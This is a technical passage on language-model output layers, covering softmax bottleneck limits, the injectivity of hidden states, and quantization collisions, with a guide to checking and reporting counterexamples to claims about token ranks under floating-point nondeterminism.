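Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, extended this kind of result to the m most probable tokens. They proved bounds showing that even a layer with random output vectors can give accurate probabilities to the top m tokens for rather large m, and their experiments with random and trained layers supported this. The guarantee doesn't cover tokens below the top m. They also derived an upper limit on the number of probabilities that any trained layer can specify.

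Counting gives a simple upper limit of this kind. Setting the relative probabilities of m tokens freely means setting m − 1 differences between logits. A hidden state has only d numbers, so m can't exceed d + 1. For d = 4,096, no layer can freely set the relative probabilities of more than 4,097 tokens. It is harder to determine whether a layer can reach that limit, because the hidden state must also keep every other token's logit low.

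Researchers still disagree about how to interpret these results. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) cites both Grivas et al. and Basri and Jacobs as evidence that the small hidden state partly limits models in practice. But Grivas et al. found few affected tokens, all in translation models, and Basri and Jacobs questioned whether the limit matters much.

Even when suitable parameters exist, training may not find them. *Lost in Backpropagation* tested this with an artificial language in which every text repeats one randomly chosen symbol. A transformer with d = 576 has enough capacity to learn the rule almost perfectly for any vocabulary size. With 16,384 symbols, the sample text from the trained model repeated its starting symbol. With 131,072 symbols, the sample was mostly wrong symbols, although each symbol had occurred about 300 times in training. None of the learning rates tested fixed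 this.

The forum post *neural networks learn bloom filters* reports a rarer kind of failure in a small experiment. A toy network with a narrow layer was trained to put its probability on any requested set of tokens. It did so almost perfectly for most random sets, but a small, separate cluster of sets received clearly less probability. A proof that good hidden states exist wouldn't rule out such a cluster, and an average over random sets could hide it.

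### Do different prompts always give different states?

The output layer predicts the next token using only the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. If two prompts had exactly the same state there, the model would give both the same next-token distribution. Some components of a transformer discard information, so such a collision seems possible.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that collisions almost never happen under these assumptions:

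- The model is a decoder-only transformer, the usual type for generating text, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length.
- All its components are real-analytic functions, which are smooth and match a power series around every point. Many common activation functions qualify, but ReLU, which has a sharp corner, doesn't. Neither does rounding.
- The developers draw the initial parameters from a continuous distribution, such as a normal distribution.
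- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Under these conditions, the probability is 1 that no two different prompts share a last-token state. The proof has five steps:

1. Choose two different prompts, and treat the squared distance between their final states as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic.
2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. With one parameter θ, for example, (θ − 3)² is zero only at θ = 3, and a random draw from a continuous distribution has probability zero of hitting exactly 3.
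3. Show that the distance isn't zero everywhere by constructing one set of parameters that separates the prompts. If they differ at the last token, the network can simply pass that token through. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy information from the first difference to the end.
4. Repeat this for every pair. There are finitely many pairs, so the probability of a collision in any of them is still zero.
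5. Show that training preserves this. A gradient descent step can stretch and bend the space of parameters, but except on a set with no volume, it can't flatten a solid region into a thin one. After any finite number of steps, the probability of landing on a collision is still zero.

Step 4 covers a domain that no sample could. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10^9,397 pairs of 1,000-token prompts.

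A property that holds with probability 1 can still fail in a particular model. Someone could create a collision by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding, so that replacing one with the other never changes the state. The theorem implies that random initialization and ordinary training won't produce one, but nobody can use it to confirm from a finished model's parameters that the model has no collisions.

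### Testing billions of pairs

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in real models. They drew 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large collections of mostly web text, and Python code, then compared the last-token states of every pair. That makes 100,000 × 99,999 / 2, or about 5 billion pairs. They counted two states as colliding if the distance between them was below 0.000001, and found no collisions in any model or layer. These are the smallest distances in four of the models:

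| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Even the smallest distance is about 1,000 times the threshold. But the pairs reuse the same 100,000 prompts, so they are far from 5 billion independent tests. Two random documents are also unlikely to be close, since they usually differ in nearly every word.

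Nikolaou and colleagues ran a second experiment where collisions seemed more likely. They took the ten prompts with the smallest distances, added every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the new states. They report comparing over 343 billion pairs per model and again finding no collisions in GPT-2 small or Gemma3-1B.

They apparently compared each prompt's continuations only with one another, since 343 billion is about ten times the number of pairs they report for Gemma's single-token prompts, which is over 34 billion. The same method would give only about 13 billion pairs for GPT-2, which has a smaller vocabulary.

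The check was exhaustive within each of the ten prompts, and no two next tokens led to the same state. But if it compared only continuations of the same prompt, it left out an obvious case to check, two similar prompts followed by the same token. Comparing every continuation of all ten Gemma prompts with every other would take about 3.4 trillion pairs.

### How close can two states be?

The theorem guarantees a distance above zero but gives no minimum. Two states 10⁻³⁰ apart satisfy it, although no practical measurement could distinguish them. The tests therefore added to the proof by measuring the size of the gaps in real models.

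The proof also doesn't guarantee that a test with a threshold will find no pairs of states closer than that threshold. In the one-parameter example, the distance |θ − 3| is zero only at θ = 3, but it is below 0.000001 for every θ between 2.999999 and 3.000001. A random draw of θ has a small but positive chance of landing in that interval. With more than 10^9,397 pairs, these small chances could add up, so some prompts may have states closer than the threshold even if no two are equal.

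The gaps between hidden states matter when recovering a prompt from them. Nikolaou and colleagues developed SIPIT, a method that tries different tokens at each position until it finds the one that produces the state recorded there. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 small's states. They proved that it tolerates errors in the recorded states if each error is less than half the smallest distance between the states that two possible next tokens would produce. The theorem doesn't give that distance, so users have to measure it.

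von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, measured the gaps in models from the Llama 3 and Qwen families in two ways. The separation margin is the smallest distance between the states of any two prompts in a sample. The other measure divides the distance between two states by the number of tokens that differ between their prompts:

‖state(s) − state(t)‖ / number of positions where s and t differ

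A low ratio means that many changes to the text barely move the state. For the most similar states in the sample, the ratio fell as prompts grew longer, so these states became harder to tell apart.

The raw distances grew in deeper layers, but von Strauss attributes this to the hidden-state vectors getting longer. The separation stayed roughly constant after correction for their length. The rise from 0.001 to 0.620 in Llama-3.1-8B may have the same cause, so it doesn't by itself show that later layers separate prompts better.

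### Collisions after rounding

Quantization saves memory and computation by storing numbers with fewer bits. Von Strauss found no collisions when rounding the hidden states to 8 bits, but found a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

Finding identical states after rounding doesn't contradict the theorem, because rounding breaks one of its assumptions. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values. If those values are 0.5 apart, 1.30 and 1.40 both become 1.5, so two different states produced by the network become identical if they differ only in such small ways.

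Nikolaou and colleagues had also tested 4-bit and 8-bit quantization and found no collisions, but they rounded the model's parameters instead of its hidden states. This produces a slightly different model, which can still compute its hidden states with higher precision. In the last layer of three models, the smallest distance between states was 1.5 to 5 times as large after this rounding. The theorem doesn't rule out collisions in the rounded models either, because their parameters no longer come from a continuous distribution, so the only evidence that there are none comes from the sample tested.

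Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a hidden state cannot be different for every prompt. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers with 32 bits each can take at most 2^131,072 values. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts than that at a length of 8,400 tokens, so at least two of them must share a state. With 4 bits per number, a length of 1,050 tokens is enough.

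This count refutes the universal claim for any such model that accepts prompts of that length, though the theorem remains true for exact real numbers. The count doesn't identify the two prompts, and a random sample would almost certainly miss them. Rounding can also create or hide differences in ordinary runs, so a tester who finds an apparent collision has to check whether it comes from the model or the arithmetic.

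## Confirming, interpreting and reporting a counterexample

Rounding can create an apparent counterexample to a claim about ranks, just as it can make different hidden states look identical. Before calling a universal claim false, a tester has to find out whether the failure comes from the model, the arithmetic or a mistake in the test. If the failure is real, the tester then has to judge how much it matters and how to revise the claim.

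### Why the same prompt can give different ranks

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. On a graphics processor, the order depends partly on the batch size, the number of prompts processed together. A prompt's logits can therefore depend on how many other prompts share its batch, even at temperature zero, where the model always outputs its most probable token.

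Rounding errors are larger in number formats with fewer fraction bits. BF16, a common format for running language models, stores 7 fraction bits, compared with 10 in FP16 and 23 in FP32. In BF16, neighbouring values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart.

In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on the same texts one at a time and in batches of 32. At 32,640 positions, they measured how much the logit gap between the top two tokens changed and counted token flips, where the top token changed.

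| Format | Smallest nonzero change | 99.9th percentile of change | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.000001 | 0.000055 | 0 |
| FP16 | 0.0078 | 0.047 | 45 |
| BF16 | 0.0625 | 0.375 | 320 |

Flips occur only at near-ties. In another FP16 run, all 62 flips occurred at positions where the gap was below 0.05. Only 4.3% of positions had a gap that small.

In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured flips while five larger or newer models wrote answers in BF16. They compared each answer written in a batch with a reference answer from software whose results don't depend on the batch. They counted only positions up to the first difference, because later positions have different preceding text in the two answers. The last column shows the largest change they saw in any of the top 50 logits on a set of calibration prompts.

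| Model | Competition mathematics | School mathematics | Programming | Largest logit change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.36% | 0.45% | 0.59% | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48% | 0.32% | 0.51% | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.67% | 0.86% | 1.27% | 4.21 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.47% | 0.61% | 0.84% | 1.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.16% | 1.02% | 1.09% | 3.88 |

The flip rates range from 0.32% to 0.59% for the two Llama models and up to 1.27% for the others. For the first four models, the reference token was always among the top three in the batched run. For the DeepSeek model, the reference token was outside the batched run's top 50 in about 10% of flips, so even a large difference in rank can be worth rechecking.

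### Near-ties at the cutoff

These flip rates are for first place. A token near rank 20 or 200 can change places more easily, because the gaps between neighbouring logits are smaller there. On the line that Narashiman and colleagues fitted to sorted logits, with α = 1.5, the gap between ranks 20 and 21 is:

1.5 × ln(21/20) = 0.073

This is about one BF16 step. If noise can change a gap by 0.375, it can move tokens ranked about 17 to 25 across a top-20 cutoff. On a flatter distribution, with α = 0.5, the range is about 10 to 42. For a top-200 cutoff with α = 1.5, about 100 tokens are close enough to cross. Rounding to BF16 would also give about eight tokens near rank 200 the same logit, so the verdict can depend on how ties are broken.

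These estimates assume that improbable tokens have about as much logit noise as probable ones. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) supports this with 50 runs per setting on four types of processor. Logits varied by similar amounts at all levels of probability, while probabilities varied much less when they were close to 0 or 1. For example, raising a logit by 0.1 raises a probability of 0.5 by about 0.025 but a probability of 0.001 by only 0.0001, though even that increase can move the token past several others in the ranking.

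### Telling noise from a real difference

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a way to check whether a company is running the model it advertises. The company and the checker use the same random seed, so with identical logits they would pick identical tokens. The checker runs the finished text through a trusted copy of the model and scores each token:

score = [z(v) + T g(v)] − [z(t) + T g(t)]

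Here t is the company's token, v is the token the checker would have picked, T is the temperature, and g is the random number that the seed assigns to each token. The score is zero when the two tokens match and counts as infinite when the company's token is outside the checker's sampling set, which used both k = 50 and p = 0.95.

Even when the text was replayed with the correct model and settings, 0.04% to 0.06% of tokens from two 8-billion-parameter models were outside that set, as were 0.01% to 0.24% of tokens from the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. All of these tokens were inside the set when the model generated them. A tester who replays text can therefore see a claim that is true by construction, such as "every generated token comes from the top-k set", appear to fail about once in 2,000 tokens. The published counts don't separate tokens outside the top 50 from those outside the top-p set.

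Rounding the parameters of the company's model to 4 bits raised the share of tokens outside the set to about 0.9% for the smaller models and 1.1% for the larger one. A single such token could come from noise or from the rounding, but the two produce them at very different rates. Karvonen and colleagues could identify 4-bit rounding almost perfectly by averaging scores over about 300 tokens, though subtler changes took thousands.

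The tester has to recompute a position more accurately to settle whether it refutes a universal claim. Averaging can't settle this, though it works for a question about the whole system, such as whether the system is running the right model.

Whether a difference counts as noise also depends on the claim. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, switching software while keeping the same settings changed the results about as much as storing some intermediate values in 8 bits. Karvonen and colleagues let the user decide whether such differences are acceptable, so a claim about exact ranks should name the software it covers.

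### Checking an apparent failure

A tester can check a suspected counterexample in five steps:

1. Run the exact context again, twice, with no other prompts in the batch. Use the saved tokens instead of the text, because a tokenizer may split the text differently the second time. Include any hidden instructions and formatting. Karvonen and colleagues found two providers of Llama 3.1 8B that used an older conversation format, which changes the context at every position.
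2. Recompute the logits in FP32, still at batch size one, and sort the complete list. Converting BF16 parameters to FP32 leaves their values unchanged and makes only the arithmetic more precise.
3. Measure the noise in the original set-up and compare it with the position's margin.
4. Look up variants of the token, such as those with a leading space or a capital letter. If the claim is about a word, one variant in the top-k set may be enough to satisfy it.
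5. Confirm that the position is in the stated domain, including the limits on text type and length, and apply the stated rule for ties.

Sorting the complete list in step 2 guards against errors in the top-k software. In 2025, a compiler bug in an approximate top-k operation affected requests to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks (InfoQ, 2025).

FP32 is a good reference because its results barely depend on the hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, and found almost no variation in FP32. Users of a closed model usually can't choose the precision, but they can repeat the request many times and report how often the token is missing from the list.

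For step 3, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty provide a protocol. They ran each text twice alone, the second time as a control, then in a batch, and compared the logits of the same tokens across the runs. If the two solo runs differ, some of the noise comes from something other than batching.

The texts used to measure noise should have the same lengths as those in the real test. With one BF16 model, texts of 512 tokens showed no noise at any of three batch sizes. At 384 tokens, about 54% of positions changed in batches of 8 or 16, but none did in batches of 32. The batch size should match too, since studies disagree about its effect. Fu and colleagues found more noise in larger batches, while Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost the same amount in batches of 2 to 64 prompts.

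If no logit changes by more than ε, two tokens can swap order only when the margin between their logits is at most 2ε, because one logit may fall by ε while the other rises by ε. A tester who measures changes in the margin directly has already counted both movements and doesn't need to double the result.

The largest noise measured in a sample may also be smaller than the largest that can occur. For Llama-3.1-8B, Chu and colleagues measured a largest change of 0.91, which suggests that flips need a gap below about 1.8. But when they rechecked every position with a gap below 2.0 and corrected any flips, 1.7% of answers still differed from the reference. All the answers matched at 4.0, the next threshold they tried. The margin check is therefore best for separating clear cases from doubtful ones, which the FP32 result should decide.

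### Two suspected failures of a top-20 claim

Suppose a researcher claims that when a model runs in FP32, the first token of the correct answer is always among the model's 20 most probable tokens. A tester screens thousands of questions in BF16 to save time and finds two apparent failures.

In one apparent counterexample, the correct token is at rank 21 with a logit of 11.25. The token at rank 20 has a logit of 11.3125, so the gap is 0.0625, a single BF16 step. The tester has measured changes of up to 0.375 in such gaps, so this result can't show which token really ranks higher.

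In FP32, the correct token might have a logit of 11.291 and its rival 11.274. The correct token then has rank 20, and the failure was an artefact. If the correct token's logit is instead 11.270, it still has rank 21, with a gap of 0.004. That gap is about 70 times the FP32 noise in the table above, so the position is a true but trivial counterexample.

If the tester can't run FP32, the position remains undecided. It is best to count undecided positions separately and give the failure rate both with and without them.

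The verdict would be different if the claim covered the model as a company serves it, in BF16 and in changing batches. A token that noise pushes to rank 21 in one run would then refute the top-20 claim, even if the same token would be in the top 20 in FP32.

In the other apparent failure, the model has to complete "The chemical symbol W stands for", and " tungsten" is at rank 900. On the line with α = 1.5, its logit is below that of the token at rank 20 by:

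1.5 × ln(900/20) = 5.7

This is about 15 times the BF16 noise, and FP32 gives nearly the same rank, so an artefact is unlikely. The tester should still look up the capitalised " Tungsten" and the first token of " wolfram", another name for the element. If " Tungsten" is at rank 3, for example, one of the top 20 tokens does begin a correct answer, and this position is not a counterexample. The claim is false if none of the top 20 tokens begins a correct answer.

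### How much a true counterexample matters

Rank alone is a poor measure of severity. The table shows the token at rank 900 in three distributions. The peaked and flat distributions are from the first section, with ties broken arbitrarily, and the sloping one follows the line with α = 1.5 over 50,000 tokens.

| Distribution | Probability of the token at rank 900 | Probability outside the top 20 |
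|---|---|---|
| Peaked | 0.00003 | 2.9% |
| Sloping | 0.000014 | 17% |
| Flat | 0.001 | 98% |

The probability outside the top 20 tokens is how often sampling from the full distribution would pick a token that a top-20 limit excludes. In the flat case, the limit removes nearly everything the model might have written. But if only one of the excluded tokens leads to a correct answer, that token's probability may matter more than the total.

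A tester can measure the effect on the output by inserting the missing token, letting the model continue many times, and comparing the results with continuations from the model's own choice. Small local changes can alter much of a text. After ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's models had flips at about 0.7% of positions, but 53.8% of its answers differed in at least one place between the solo and batched runs. Answers with different wording can still reach the same result, so the tester should also score the final answers.

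How serious the failure is for the tungsten question depends on how someone uses the top-20 set. The model gives " tungsten" a probability of 0.000014, so it would write that token only about once in 70,000 attempts even without a limit. Restricting it to the top 20 therefore barely lowers its accuracy. But the failure is serious for a program that tries each of the top 20 tokens in turn and checks the resulting answers, because it can never reach the correct one.

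A true counterexample can also be harmless, like the answer letters missing from Karmakar and Chatterjee's top-200 lists, which barely affected the confidence scores.

### Revising the claim

The table shows five ways to respond to a true counterexample to the top-20 claim.

| Response | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the domain | The claim covers only arithmetic questions | A new test in the narrower domain |
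| Raise k | The token is always in the top 1,000 | A new test at the higher k |
| Replace k with a probability mass | The token is always in the top-p set for p = 0.99 | The size of the set, and a new check of every position |
| State a failure rate | The token is outside the top 20 for fewer than 1% of questions | A random or correctly weighted sample |
| Drop the claim | The top-20 set may omit the correct token | The counterexample |

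Raising k just enough to include the worst case observed usually isn't safe. Suppose the highest rank in a random sample of 3,000 questions is 900. A second sample of the same size has about a 50% chance of containing a higher rank, because the highest rank among all 6,000 questions is equally likely to be in either sample.

Replacing k with a probability mass can make the claim stricter at some positions, so a position that passed the old test may fail the new one. For example, if one token has a probability of 0.995, the top-p set for p = 0.99 contains only that token. A correct token at rank 2 is then in the top 20 but outside the top-p set.

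A failure rate is often the most useful replacement for a refuted claim, since many applications can tolerate rare failures. But if the claim was meant to guarantee safety or completeness, a low failure rate may not be enough, and the researcher should drop the claim or add a fallback for missing tokens.

### When narrowing the domain is legitimate

Mathematicians have long faced the same choice. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, examines it through a conjecture about polyhedra, solids with flat faces:

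V − E + F = 2

V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube, V − E + F = 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. For a cube with a smaller cubic hole inside it, V − E + F = 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, so the conjecture is false if this shape counts as a polyhedron.

One response, which Lakatos calls monster-barring, is to redefine "polyhedron" to exclude the hollow cube. Another is exception-barring, which keeps the definition but limits the conjecture, either by excluding the known kind of exception, such as solids with cavities, or by restricting it to a class that seems safe, such as solids without dents or holes.

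In lemma-incorporation, one instead looks for the step in the proof that fails for the counterexample. The proof removes one face and stretches the rest flat, which is impossible for the hollow cube. The revised theorem therefore covers only polyhedra that can be stretched flat in this way, and this condition explains why the original theorem failed for the hollow cube.

Claims about language models are seldom proved, but there is often a reason to expect them to hold. For example, "c" is expected to rank high because it stands in for every word that begins with it, but that reason doesn't apply in a passage of Russian. If the claim fails in Russian text, a researcher can therefore legitimately limit it to English prose, provided that they say so and report how much of the original domain is now excluded. That reason wouldn't justify removing only the web page where the claim failed.

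The tester must also be able to apply the new boundary without knowing whether the property holds. "English prose" meets this condition, but "positions where a word beginning with c is plausible" doesn't if the tester judges plausibility by the rank of "c", because that would make the claim true by definition.

A claim that has been narrowed to exclude failures needs to be tested on fresh data, even if there was a good reason to narrow it. Suppose a tester takes 30 positions from each of 100 websites, and the property fails at random at 0.5% of positions on every site. The tester should expect about 15 failures, spread over about 14 sites. If the tester removes those sites, the remaining 2,580 positions contain no failures, because the tester used the failures to choose which sites to remove. The rule of three then seems to put the failure rate below 0.12%. The true rate on the remaining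 sites is still 0.5%, and a new sample of 2,580 positions from them would contain about 13 failures.

### A reporting template

A report should let readers repeat the test and see what it could have missed. The template below contains invented results for the claim about "c", based on the test plan given earlier, with six failures in the weak stratum and none elsewhere. The 97.5% upper bounds for the two strata are then 0.435% and 0.123%. Weighted by each stratum's share of the positions, the bound for the whole domain is:

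0.05 × 0.435% + 0.95 × 0.123% = 0.14%

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The token "c" has rank 200 or better at every position in the domain |
| Domain | Long's web-text model with the split "c", in FP32; word beginnings with at most 1,000 tokens before them, in a named collection of human-written web pages; 10 million positions on 16,000 pages; tied tokens take the worst rank |
| Sampling method | Random draws from two strata chosen after a separate pilot; the weak stratum contains positions after words that usually have the same successor |
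| Positions and documents | 6,000 positions on 4,900 pages |
| Failures per stratum | Weak stratum: 6 of 3,000; rest: 0 of 3,000 |
| Failure rate | Estimate 0.01%; upper bound 0.14%, with at least 95% confidence |
| Noise check | Largest change in the margin between solo and batched runs: 0.00004; smallest gap at a failure: 0.02; undecided positions: 0 |
| Worst case | Text ending "the President of the United"; "c" at rank 2,140, with a logit 3.4 below the cutoff; the top 200 hold 99.99% of the probability; full context saved as tokens in an attached file |
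| Search effort | 1.5 million earlier word beginnings on the same pages, with 148 failures; 20,000 positions similar to those with the smallest margins, with 210 failures; none of these count towards the failure rate |
| Conclusion | The universal claim is false; the estimated failure rate and its upper bound replace it |
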